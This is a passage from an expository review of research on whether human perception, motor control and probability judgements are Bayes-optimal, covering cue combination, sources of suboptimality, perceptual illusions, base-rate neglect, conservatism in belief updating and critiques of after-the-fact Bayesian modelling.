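They add causes that could affect any part, such as imprecise calculation, and faults in the experiment, such as too little practice. Most of these explanations are untested, and several can fit the same finding. For example, answers might drift toward the previous one because people expect the world to stay the same (an effect of the prior) or because recent stimuli distort how the brain registers new ones (an effect on the likelihood).

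If optimality is judged relative to the observer's own prior, likelihood and loss function, behaviour is suboptimal only when the decision rule is faulty. Rahnev and Denison point out that this makes optimality too easy to achieve, because a person who shuts their eyes and guesses at random has an uninformative likelihood, and guessing is optimal given that likelihood.

They advise researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build models of the whole decision, give each part equal attention, and test each proposed cause in further experiments. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to know how perception works, but researchers still have to compare behaviour with the optimum to test the as-if claim.

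### Combining the senses, with less than the predicted gain

After Ernst and Banks found near-optimal use of sight and touch, many researchers reported similar results for other pairs of senses. Rahnev and Denison warn that failures may be underreported, because optimality is usually the result the experimenters expect. In the failures they did find, people either combined the senses with the wrong weights or did no better with two senses than with one.

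Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, tested the weights people give to sight and hearing. They set out to replicate a well-known 2004 experiment by Alais and Burr, in which people located a blurry blob and a click about as well as the ideal formula predicted. They registered their plan in advance and tested 36 people, enough to detect an error of about 0.06 in the weights. They adjusted the blob's size for each person until sight was about as precise as hearing, so the formula predicted a weight of roughly 0.5 for each.

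Participants gave sight significantly more weight than the formula predicted, yet the variance of their judgements fell about as much as predicted. Both results can hold because small departures from the optimal weights barely change the variance. If each sense alone has a variance of 1, the optimal weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a combined variance of 0.50, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.52. Meijer and colleagues confirmed with simulations that standard methods detect wrong weights more easily than excess variance. Studies that report an optimal gain in precision may therefore have missed errors in the weights.

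One proposed explanation is that people weren't sure the blob and the click came from one source, which the ideal formula assumes. A Bayesian observer with that doubt shouldn't fuse the two signals completely. This explanation is reasonable, but it accounts for the result only after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to vary how likely a shared source seems and predict how the weights on the two signals would change.

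Other experiments have found a smaller gain in precision than the formula predicts. *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) found this when people judged the rate and the location of sights and sounds. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 30 people judged weight by sight, by touch, and by both. For the average person, the worse sense was 1.31 times as noisy as the better one, so combining them ideally should have cut the noise to about 20% below that of the better sense alone. With both senses, 24 people became more precise and six became less precise. As a group, they were more precise with both senses than with their best single sense, but by less than predicted.

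Part of the shortfall in such studies may come from measurement error. Because the formula for the combined variance is concave, random errors in the measured single-sense variances make the predicted variance slightly too small on average. This bias is probably too small to explain why some people do worse with two senses than with one.

The most striking failure is in *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*. People judged which direction they were moving in from sight, from the physical sensation of movement, or from both, and answered whenever they were ready. Nobody was significantly more precise with both than with the better one alone. When the visual motion was clearest, all but one were significantly less precise with both than with sight alone.

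The title nevertheless calls their behaviour optimal because the researchers' model includes time. The model's observer collects evidence from both senses and trades precision against speed. The model accounts for people's reaction times as well as their choices, and because it could have failed to fit those extra data, calling the behaviour optimal is more than a relabelling. The same answers are still clearly suboptimal if only precision matters.

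When people are navigating and their landmarks point one way while their sense of their own movement points another, they often follow one cue instead of averaging the two. Zhao and Warren, in a commentary on Rahnev and Denison, note that walking somewhere in between would get them lost. A Bayesian observer who suspected that one cue was wrong would also follow just one, so doing this isn't a failure in itself. It is harder to explain why people sometimes follow the less reliable cue.

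### Does the loss arise in sensing, reasoning or choosing?

An observer can lose accuracy through noisy senses, wrong or imprecise reasoning, or an erratic final choice. Some experiments try to separate these causes.

In Acerbi's 2012 timing experiment, most people learned two-peaked distributions poorly, but the results didn't show whether the difficulty was in learning the distribution or in calculating with it. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) removed the need for learning by displaying the prior on the screen as a row of 100 dots, whose arrangement changed from trial to trial. Participants were told to think of the dots as children in a courtyard, one of whom had thrown a ball. A yellow dot marked where the ball landed, and longer throws were less accurate. Participants had to circle the child who threw it.

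The researchers scored people by their chance of circling the right child, divided by the best achievable chance. All 24 people first trained on bell-shaped rows. One group of eight then continued with them and scored 0.89. A group that switched to mostly two-peaked rows also scored 0.89, and a group that switched to single-peaked rows of unusual shapes scored 0.83. The groups' scores weren't significantly different. So two-peaked distributions weren't especially hard when people could see them, and the earlier trouble was probably in learning them. Over the whole experiment, people missed about 13% of the achievable successes, even though everything they needed was on the screen.

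To find out why, Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 models, each with a different mix of possible faults. In the best one, people slightly misjudged how accurate the throws were, estimated the shape of the row imprecisely, and had occasional lapses. Most importantly, they chose as if from a noisy copy of the posterior. The model raises the posterior to a power k and chooses each position with a probability proportional to the result. A very large k means always choosing the peak. With k = 1, people would choose each position as often as it is likely to be right (probability matching), but the data ruled this out. Noise in the reasoning and noise in the choice both produce this pattern, so the model can't be used to distinguish them.

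Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task that could. People saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, or "cards", at about three per second, and then said which of two decks the cards came from. One deck's orientations centred on 45° clockwise and the other's on 45° counterclockwise, but both were so spread out that a single card gave little information about which deck it came from. Another condition used three decks.

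The number of cards helps to separate the causes. Noise in the final choice is added once, however many cards there are, whereas noise in seeing or reasoning is added with every card. The variability of people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so noise in the final choice couldn't be the main cause. Noisy vision also explained the errors poorly, because it would have to blur orientation by 19° with two decks and 23° with three, though the cards were of the same kind. In a second experiment, the researchers asked about the last card alone on some trials and measured a threshold of only 2.4°.

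With all three causes in one model, noise in reasoning accounted for 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. In the first experiment, noise in reasoning alone would make people depart from the ideal choice on an estimated 13% of trials, compared with 2% for vision alone and 3% for choosing alone.

In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues secretly showed every sequence twice. A fixed bias tends to produce the same mistake both times, while random noise often produces different answers. Fixed biases, which included giving too much weight to recent cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal, accounted for 33% of the loss with two decks and 37% with three. The researchers attributed the remaining two thirds to noise, which removed 29% of the information in each card in the two-deck condition.

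The "noise" in this analysis is everything that didn't repeat, so it would include changes in a person's strategy. Even so, the result tempers the argument in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) that wrong inference, rather than noisy inference, is a major reason why behaviour varies. In the card task, wrong inference accounted for about a third of the variation.

Shivkumar, Cappelloni and colleagues show in *Inferring sources of suboptimality in perceptual decision making* that a standard two-choice task can't distinguish sensory noise from imprecise calculation, because both have the same effect on the data. They separated the two with a task in which people located sounds while seeing lights that gave no clue to the right answer. When the stimuli lasted longer, people's senses became less noisy and their calculations more precise.

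If people reason noisily, they should allow for that noise as they allow for a blurry image. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, found that people don't allow for the noise in their own reasoning. Participants judged the average tilt of several striped patches. When the researchers made the patches fainter, people adjusted almost optimally. When they made the tilts more varied, which makes averaging harder, people were overconfident and neglected how common each answer was. They behaved like an observer who wrongly assumes that their own averaging is free of noise. This would help to explain why people judge the height of a bar at a glance so well but do worse when they have to add up many separate clues.

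These shortfalls don't show that people use crude shortcuts instead of Bayesian reasoning. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* notes that people can calculate imprecisely whether they use Bayesian reasoning or a shortcut. A fair comparison therefore needs at least four models, with a precise and an imprecise version of each strategy. Researchers who compare only a perfect Bayesian model with a shortcut model may choose the wrong strategy, because people who are Bayesian but imprecise match neither.

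People seem not to use what they know about the scatter of their movements, or to use it badly. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people spent a day on a reaching task and still aimed at the wrong spot. On a second day, some of them also saw summaries of their own errors but did no better than the rest.

### Illusions that go against the prior

So far the errors have mostly been matters of degree. Some illusions are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because perception moves away from what people expect. If you lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Small things are usually lighter, so averaging that expectation with the evidence should make the smaller one feel lighter.

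In 2010 Brayanov and Smith studied the size–weight illusion in both movement and perception. They asked people to hold one hand steady while the other hand lifted an object off it, which requires the brain to anticipate the object's weight. The hand's movements were biased toward the expected weight, as Bayes' rule predicts. When the same people compared the weights of two objects, their judgements were biased the other way, which Brayanov and Smith called "anti-Bayesian". Together, the results are a problem for any account in which the brain uses a single weight estimate for everything.

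Peters, Ma and Shams replied in 2016 that earlier Bayesian models had left out density. In their model, people evaluate several hypotheses about the two objects' relative density and use the result to estimate the weights. A small object that weighs as much as a large one must be denser, but the model makes it feel heavier only if at least one hypothesis makes it dense enough to outweigh the large one. The model reproduces the illusion, and Peters and colleagues also derived a new prediction from it and confirmed it in an experiment. But the modeller has a lot of freedom in choosing the density hypotheses, and the model is about perceived weight, so it doesn't by itself explain why the hand behaved differently.

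A similar problem arises with tilt. Vertical and horizontal edges are especially common in everyday scenes, so a Bayesian observer should see a nearly vertical line as closer to vertical than it is. People instead see it as further from vertical than it is, an error called a repulsive bias.

Wei and Stocker answered in 2015 with the efficient-coding hypothesis, proposed by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow in 1961, which holds that the senses have limited capacity and devote most of it to common stimuli. In their model, the brain registers tilt on an internal scale that spreads out common tilts and squeezes rare ones together. If the spacing exactly matches how common each tilt is, equal lengths of the scale are equally probable, so the prior does not shift the estimate along it. Noise moves the reading equally far in either direction along the scale. But for a line slightly off vertical,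 the same distance on the scale covers more degrees on the side away from vertical, where tilts are rarer. The average of the plausible tilts is therefore further from vertical than the true tilt.

For small noise and squared loss, the result is a simple formula:

bias = ½ × rate at which the variance changes with tilt

The variance here is the variance of the noise, measured in degrees of tilt. It is lowest at vertical and rises on either side, so the bias is away from vertical. If the variance grows by 2 square degrees for each degree of tilt, the line should look 1° more tilted than it is.

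The explanation first accounted for a repulsion that other researchers had already reported, but it also had further consequences. It depends on noise inside the observer, so noise in the stimulus itself, as in a pattern made of scattered lines, should affect the bias differently. Wei and Stocker found this difference in published data. In 2017 they generalised the formula into a law that relates perceptual bias to discrimination thresholds. Researchers measure the two separately, so the law could easily have failed. It fitted published results for many kinds of stimuli, though Wei and Stocker did not run new experiments to test it.

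In 2024 Hahn and Wei combined the competing explanations of perceptual bias. In their theory, the total bias is the sum of an attraction toward the prior, a repulsion from the values that the senses encode most precisely, and a shift away from the ends of the range. The theory covers orientation, colour and magnitude, and gives a rule for the direction of the bias, but it mostly organises known biases. Because it includes both attraction and repulsion, it can fit a bias in either direction unless researchers measure the prior and the precision of encoding independently.

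### Optimality as a working hypothesis

In *Credo for optimality*, one of 27 commentaries published with the review, Stocker uses the work on tilt to argue against abandoning optimality. He and Wei discovered the law by asking which assumption of the standard model might be wrong, and settling on the shape of the noise, rather than labelling the repulsion suboptimal and stopping there. Stocker expects that most of the shortfalls in the review will turn out to reflect limits inside the observer, and that people will prove optimal given those limits.

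Stocker also argues that assuming optimality lets researchers build a quantitative model of a new task before they collect any data. Calling behaviour suboptimal only rejects a hypothesis. A rival theory would have to make its own predictions and explain why people come close to the ideal in some conditions and not in others. Rahnev and Denison propose working toward a standard observer model that would predict behaviour in many tasks, but they say it could be anything from a Bayesian model to a "bag of tricks". Stocker is right that this isn't yet a competing theory.

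In their response, Rahnev and Denison accept that optimality is a useful research strategy, but not that its success shows that people are optimal. Someone who responds to every failure of an optimal model by adding a constraint has assumed optimality from the start, so no experiment can count against it. Rahnev and Denison add that if doubtful assumptions invalidate a finding of suboptimality, they also invalidate any finding of optimality that rests on them.

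They ask researchers to verify each new constraint independently of the behaviour it was introduced to explain. Wei and Stocker's account largely meets this standard, because discrimination thresholds are a separate measurement. The proposal that people place extra value on being right, which would make their reluctance to follow payoffs optimal, has had little independent testing.

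## Do people revise their stated beliefs by Bayes' rule?

In the experiments on perception and movement, people pointed, pressed keys or said which of two bars was taller. Few had to put a number on their uncertainty. When psychologists and economists ask people outright how probable something is, the answers usually depart from Bayes' rule, even when the problem supplies every figure needed to apply it.

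### Bags of poker chips

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues asked people to solve problems like this one. One bag contains 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

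The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The coin makes the prior odds 1 to 1. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97.

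In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), Edwards described a bag that is equally likely to hold 700 red and 300 blue chips or 300 red and 700 blue. Twelve chips are drawn at random, with replacement, and eight are red and four are blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 0.97, but Edwards reported that most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8. An answer of 0.7 would be right after a single red chip. Edwards called this error conservatism, and estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should.

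Researchers now often measure such errors with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It is Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1, whereas an answer of 0.75 to the chip problem implies a b of about one third. The weight on the prior, a, doesn't affect the answer to that problem, because the log of even odds is zero. Experiments that set the prior with a fair coin therefore can't show whether people neglect it.

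Edwards considered three explanations for conservatism. People might underestimate how strong the evidence from each chip is, judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly, or dislike stating probabilities close to 0 or 1. He favoured the second explanation, and proposed that in practical settings people should judge each piece of evidence separately and a computer should combine their judgements.

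### Neglected base rates

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found an error that seems to go the other way. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they told one group that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Each person read several sketches and estimated the chance that each one described an engineer. The two groups' average answers differed by only about five percentage points.

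The difference between the groups' priors should make the odds that a man is an engineer (7/3)², or about 5.4, times higher in one group than in the other, whatever his sketch contains. If the group with few engineers puts the chance at 50% for some sketch, the other group should put it at 84%. People used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch. Given a sketch with no useful information about the man's profession, they said 50% in both groups. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judged the probability by how closely the man resembled a typical engineer, a shortcut they called representativeness.

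Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. The base rate is the prior given by how common something is. A person can show both base-rate neglect and conservatism, by giving too little weight to the prior and to the evidence.

Errors in applying Bayes' rule matter particularly in medicine. In 1982, David Eddy asked doctors how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer, given a prior probability of 1%. The test detected 79% of cancers and gave a false positive for about 10% of women without cancer, so the correct answer was about 8%. Bowers and Davis report that 95 out of 100 doctors gave an answer near the 79% detection rate. Eddy's sample was informal, but Steurer and colleagues found in 2002 that only 22% of general practitioners could correctly estimate a patient's low probability of disease after a positive test. Those doctors were attending courses on evidence-based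 medicine, so the figure for all general practitioners may be lower.

Eddy suspected that the doctors were confusing the probability of a positive test given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive test. If so, they were answering a different question rather than giving too little weight to the prior.

How serious base-rate neglect looks depends on the problem. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence comes from problems with extremely low base rates, high hit rates and few false alarms. If half the patients are ill and the test is right for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy, a doctor who simply repeats the hit rate correctly estimates an 80% chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. But the problems usually studied do have a practical counterpart in screening for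 rare diseases.

### Counting people instead of percentages

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) that percentages are the wrong way to test people. They proposed using natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single population, like the 200,000 men in the lung cancer example. In Eddy's problem, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 95 of the 990 women without cancer, which means that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have it. These counts already include the base rate, so people don't have to remember to use it.

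In one experiment, people reasoned correctly on 16% of problems with probabilities and on 46% of the same problems with natural frequencies. When the same researchers later tested doctors, the rate rose from 10% to 46%. McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 articles in 2017 and found a smaller benefit, estimating that natural frequencies raise the proportion of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%.

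Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought the mind evolved to deal with counts, because people met information about risks one case at a time long before anyone invented percentages. Their critics think natural frequencies help mainly by making it obvious which group is part of which and by leaving less arithmetic to do. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage did part of the multiplication for people but kept the percentages, correct answers rose from 16% to 28%, which gives the critics some support. Natural frequencies did better than that, so the arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation.

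Either way, the effect is hard to explain with a Bayesian account given only at Marr's computational level, because the two versions of the problem have the same prior, likelihoods and answer. To explain why people solve one version and fail the other, an account has to include how the mind represents numbers and what it does with them.

### Strong evidence and weak evidence

Daniel Benjamin reviewed half a century of such experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019). Pooling the data, he found that people typically give less than full weight to both the prior and the evidence, so a and b in Grether's formula are both below 1. In people's use of evidence, he called underinference (treating it as weaker than it is) "by far the dominant direction of bias".

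But the experiments covered a narrow range of evidence strengths. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that in studies where people saw a single draw from one of two mirror-image bags, the proportions were never closer to even than 60:40. They suspected that people would make too much of weaker evidence.

They reasoned that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but only roughly how strong it is. Someone with no idea of its strength would treat every piece of evidence as moderately strong, and would therefore overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone with a rough idea would do the same to a lesser degree. On this account, people correct an uncertain impression of strength toward the usual strength, just as a Bayesian observer corrects a blurry glimpse toward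 the usual position.

To test this, they told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades in the reverse proportions. The computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and people said how likely each deck was. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions hard to work out exactly. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

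perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength is the log of the likelihood ratio. An exponent of 1 would mean full sensitivity to strength, and 0 would mean none. The table shows the curve converted back into probabilities.

| Correct probability for the likelier deck | Probability implied by the fitted curve | Weight on the card |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.3 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
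| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 75.6% | 0.8 |
| 95.3% | 88.4% | 0.7 |

People treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. In probabilities, though, overreacting to the weakest evidence shifts the answer by only about half a percentage point, whereas the underreaction at the bottom of the table shifts it by seven points. The overreaction can't be due to a dislike of saying "50%", because 96% of people said "50%" when the decks were identical.

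Augenblick and colleagues registered their prediction in advance, so they didn't invent the explanation to suit the data, but it is less clear that the result favours Bayes' rule. People who apply the rule to a noisy impression of strength would behave this way, but the researchers also show that various non-Bayesian ways of correcting the impression produce the same pattern. They also estimated the two numbers in the curve from the participants' answers, so the theory predicted that overreaction would turn into underreaction somewhere, but not that it would happen at 64%.

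The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 500 people, which varied the prior by adding decks so that the target deck had a probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The estimated weight on the prior was 0.98, close to full weight and much higher than the engineers-and-lawyers study would suggest. People neglected the prior noticeably only when the card was strong evidence. Most of the neglect disappeared when the prior was this easy to see, as one deck among three or four.

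The researchers then studied a problem where nobody supplies the probabilities. They asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning before and after each of several baskets, and compared the answers with a statistical forecast. Fans overreacted to baskets early in a game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the last quarter, which can be decisive. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern on a test that compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they resolve. The prices moved too much when the outcome was far in the future and too little when it was near.

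This seems to explain only part of Edwards's conservatism. The eight red and four blue chips are strong evidence, slightly stronger than anything in the card experiment. Extending the fitted curve that far gives an answer of about 0.90, which is below the correct 0.97 but well above the 0.7 to 0.8 that people gave Edwards. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the need to combine evidence from 12 chips, since Augenblick and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that people react less to several cards than to a single card carrying the same total evidence. This fits Edwards's own explanation and the results of the card task of Drugowitsch and colleagues, where people's errors grew with each extra pattern they had to take into account.

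Other economists trace the same errors to limited attention. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models people who build a simplified picture of the problem from its most noticeable features, then process that picture imprecisely. In the model of *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people start from the strength of evidence they are used to and adjust only for the features they attend to, so neglecting one feature produces the pattern in the card experiment. Simple urn problems make it hard to tell these accounts apart from Augenblick and colleagues', because all of them predict that people perceive the strength of evidence as closer to something familiar.

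### Choosing an urn instead of naming a probability

People do much better when they only have to choose the more likely option. In a 1995 experiment by El-Gamal and Grether, students in California knew that two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of the balls in cage B were of one type. The experimenters chose a cage by a random method with known odds, such as rolling a die, and drew six balls from it with replacement. The students then picked the cage they thought more likely. El-Gamal and Grether concluded that Bayes' rule was the best single description of the choices.

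*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the choices of 221 of these students and of 79 others who did similar tasks in Wisconsin. It measured efficiency, the chance of picking the right cage divided by the chance a perfect Bayesian would have. The California students scored 93% and the Wisconsin students 96.5%. The Wisconsin students made the same choice as a perfect Bayesian on only 82% of trials, but most of their errors came when the two cages were almost equally likely, so the errors reduced their efficiency only slightly.

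These scores somewhat overstate how well people do. In the California task even a perfect Bayesian would be right only 70% of the time, so a coin toss, which is right half the time, would score 71%. The students were right about 65% of the time, roughly three quarters of the way from a coin toss to the ideal.

The reanalysis also weakens El-Gamal and Grether's conclusion. A model in which people hold Bayesian beliefs but sometimes make errors fitted the California data significantly worse than one that let the weights on the prior and the evidence vary. The best overall fit gave the evidence about 1.3 times as much weight as the prior. On the six-ball task in Wisconsin, the model classified about a third of the students as weighting the two almost equally, 44% as giving more weight to the evidence, and 24% as giving more weight to the prior. Mu and colleagues gave the problems to ChatGPT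 models too. GPT-3.5 scored about 12% below the Wisconsin students, GPT-4o scored 1% above them, and o1 came close to 100%.

Efficient choices don't imply accurate beliefs. A conservative student who gives both the prior and the evidence a third of their proper weight will put the probability at 0.76 when it should be 0.97, and at 0.53 when it should be 0.6. The student will still choose the more probable cage every time, because the belief is always on the correct side of one half. Conservatism of the sort Edwards found would therefore not show up in this experiment.

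Average answers can also be closer to Bayes' rule than the individual answers behind them. Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, told people the prior probability of each of two states, from 1/6 to 5/6, and asked for a new probability after each of several noisy signals. On average the answers were close to Bayes' rule, whether or not people stood to earn a bonus in one of the states. But individuals differed widely, and the average was close partly because their errors offset one another.

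Some people use a simpler method than weighing the evidence. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, showed 198 people samples of 2, 5 or 10 balls and asked which of two equally likely jars each sample came from. In the hardest condition, the rarer colour made up 20% of the balls in one jar and 10% in the other. Each ball of the rarer colour doubles the odds that the sample came from the first jar, while each ball of the common colour multiplies those odds by 8/9.

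Models based on Bayes' rule gave the best fit for 55% of people in this condition and 86% in an easier one, where the proportions were 40% and 10%. Many of these people gave a rare ball the wrong weight, or favoured one jar from the start. Everyone else seemed to use shortcuts, such as choosing the first jar whenever they saw a rare ball.

In the hard condition, that shortcut gives the Bayesian answer for every possible sample of two or five balls, and for ten balls it fails only when exactly one is rare. The two strategies would give different answers on about 5 of 42 trials. Eissa and colleagues checked beforehand, on simulated data, that they could distinguish their models, but the percentages are best read as approximate because so few of each person's trials separate the strategies.

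### Everyday predictions

The strongest evidence that people's stated beliefs can be Bayesian comes from questions that don't mention probability. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will take in total, and how long a man who is now 18 will live. Other questions concerned the baking times of cakes, the lengths of poems and the reigns of pharaohs.

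For most topics, the researchers took the prior from real records of how the quantity is distributed. For the likelihood, they assumed that you come across the film, or the man, at a random moment in its course, so if the total is T, each moment up to T is equally likely, with a probability proportional to 1/T. The prediction is the median of the posterior.

The shape of the prior decides what kind of prediction is best. Human lifespans cluster around an average, so the best guess for anyone young is close to that average, whatever their exact age. Film takings have no typical size. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, and the probability of a total T falls roughly as 1/T^γ, where γ is a constant. The best prediction is then a multiple of what you have seen:

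predicted total = 2^(1/γ) × amount so far

With γ = 2, for example, a film that has taken $10 million should end up with about $14 million.

People's median answers followed the predicted curves closely for most topics, multiplying or staying near the average as the predictions required. The main exception was the pharaohs, whose reigns people overestimated, as they would if their prior had roughly the right shape but too high an average. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded, as quoted by Bowers and Davis, that "everyday cognitive judgments follow the same optimal statistical principles as perception and memory". The priors came from public records, which made this a tougher test than fitting priors to the answers afterwards.

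However, the curves describe groups, since each person made only one prediction on each topic. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, proposed that each person recalls only a few cases. In one version, you recall some films and name the lowest total that is higher than the amount so far. If none is higher, you guess slightly more than that amount. They found that two remembered cases per person were enough to reproduce the group's accuracy, and explained the spread of individual answers better than near-complete knowledge of the distribution did.

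A group whose members each recall only two examples can even match the Bayesian answer exactly. Suppose film takings follow a power law with γ = 2, and each person recalls two films that both took more than $10 million and answers with the smaller figure. The chance that one such film took more than a larger amount, $x million, is 10/x, so the chance that both did is (10/x)². The posterior gives the same chance that the total is above $x million. The group's median answer will therefore be the Bayesian $14 million, though no one in the group knows the distribution and one person in ten will say more than $32 million.

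Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) replied in *The Wisdom of Individuals* with an experiment that studied one person at a time. They repeatedly took a person's prediction, picked a random point below it, and used that as the next question. If people answer by drawing from their posterior, the distribution of a person's answers converges to that person's prior. The resulting distributions resembled the real ones and were too rich to come from someone who remembered only a few cases. This is good evidence against the two-case version, provided people do answer that way. It is evidence about what people know, and doesn't show whether they multiply a prior by a likelihood.

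### Reaching and urn problems

People can't solve Edwards's chip problem but look Bayesian when they reach for a target, partly because reaching can't reveal the same error. In Körding and Wolpert's task, someone who gives both the expectation and the flash a third of their proper precision will still calculate the right weighted average and point to the right place. They will be far too unsure of the result, but the task doesn't measure confidence and would reveal only errors that change the relative weights of the expectation and the flash.

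Such an imbalance would also be easier to detect in an urn problem, because the proportions of chips in Edwards's bags determine the one right answer. Körding and Wolpert had no separate measure of sensory noise, so they could not say exactly what the right weights were. Ernst and Banks measured the noise separately, and their results are better evidence that people weigh perceptual evidence well. Much of the urn data also looked Bayesian once Augenblick and colleagues allowed for noise in people's impressions of how strong the evidence was.

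The participants also differed in experience. Körding and Wolpert's had made a thousand reaches before the trials that were analysed, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's saw the proportion of engineers once, as a number in a paragraph. In the card experiments, people's misjudgements of strength shrank over a dozen or so rounds without any lessons in Bayes' rule. Practice isn't always enough, since the people who merged two sets of time intervals had also practised.

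Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, had the same people choose between gambles with written probabilities and gambles where the chance of winning was their own chance of hitting a small target. With written probabilities, people gave too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. With targets they did the opposite, so the motor system didn't handle probabilities correctly either. The experiment didn't test how people revise their beliefs, but it shows that they treat a probability differently when they know it from their own movements than when they read it. That difference could be enough to make the same person look Bayesian in one laboratory and not in another.

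## Are Bayesian models adjusted after the fact to fit the data?

When an experimenter puts 700 red chips in a bag, or decides how far a cursor will jump on average, the correct prior is known. For most of what people see and judge, it isn't, so the modeller has to choose the prior, the likelihood and the loss function, often after seeing the data the model is meant to reproduce. Between 2011 and 2013, several critics argued that Bayesian researchers made these choices so freely that a good fit meant little. This criticism is more accurate for some models than for others.

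### Why low-contrast motion looks slow

Drifting stripes look slower when their contrast is low, so that the light and dark stripes are almost the same grey. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts*, explained this as Bayesian inference. Low contrast makes the measurement of speed noisier, so people rely more on what they expect, which Weiss and colleagues assumed to be slow movement.

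A simple version of the model shows how much depends on that assumption. If the measurement has a bell-shaped error and the observer picks the most probable speed, then

perceived speed = measured speed + s × variance of the measurement

where s is the slope of the logarithm of the prior at that speed. If slow speeds are more probable, s is negative. Say it is −0.2, with speeds in degrees of visual angle per second. A clear pattern, measured with a variance of 1, looks 0.2 degrees per second too slow, and a faint one with a variance of 4 looks 0.8 too slow. If the prior is flat, s is zero and contrast makes no difference. If the prior rises with speed, s is positive and faint patterns look too fast.

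So the model can produce an illusion in either direction, depending on the prior. Weiss and colleagues wrote that they had "no direct evidence" for their slow prior, though it did account for the direction in which people see some ambiguous patterns move. Bowers and Davis nevertheless made it their first example of a prior with no support apart from the data it explains. They also objected to the model's "gain control" function, which converts the contrast on the screen into perceived contrast. Weiss and colleagues had justified this function only by the better fit. Bowers and Davis also doubted that an optimal observer would use one slow prior for everything, since an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind move at different speeds.

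Thompson, Brooks and Hammett reported in 2006 that the illusion often reverses at high speeds, so that people overestimate the speed of faint patterns. In the same year Stocker and Simoncelli, who had worked out five people's priors from comparisons of moving patterns, wrote that their model could fit a reversal with "a prior that increases at high speeds", which would change the sign of s in the formula. Bowers and Davis point out that the only motivation for this new prior was the data it would have to fit.

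It would also differ from the priors that Stocker and Simoncelli recovered. *Biased perception leads to biased action* (2014) summarises such priors with a curve that is flat at slow speeds, falls at medium to high speeds, and flattens again at very high ones. With a flat prior, the illusion should fade at high speeds but not reverse.

### Has anyone measured the slow-speed prior?

A prior recovered from people's speed judgements shows what they would have to expect to be Bayesian, but not whether that expectation is accurate. For example, *Biologically Inspired Dynamic Textures for Probing Motion Perception* (2015) based the general shape of the prior on the speeds found in natural images, but took its slope from the experimental results and let it differ between coarse and fine patterns. A follow-up, *Bayesian Modeling of Motion Perception using Dynamical Stochastic Textures* (2016), acknowledged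 that there was no conclusive support for a prior that depends on how fine the pattern is.

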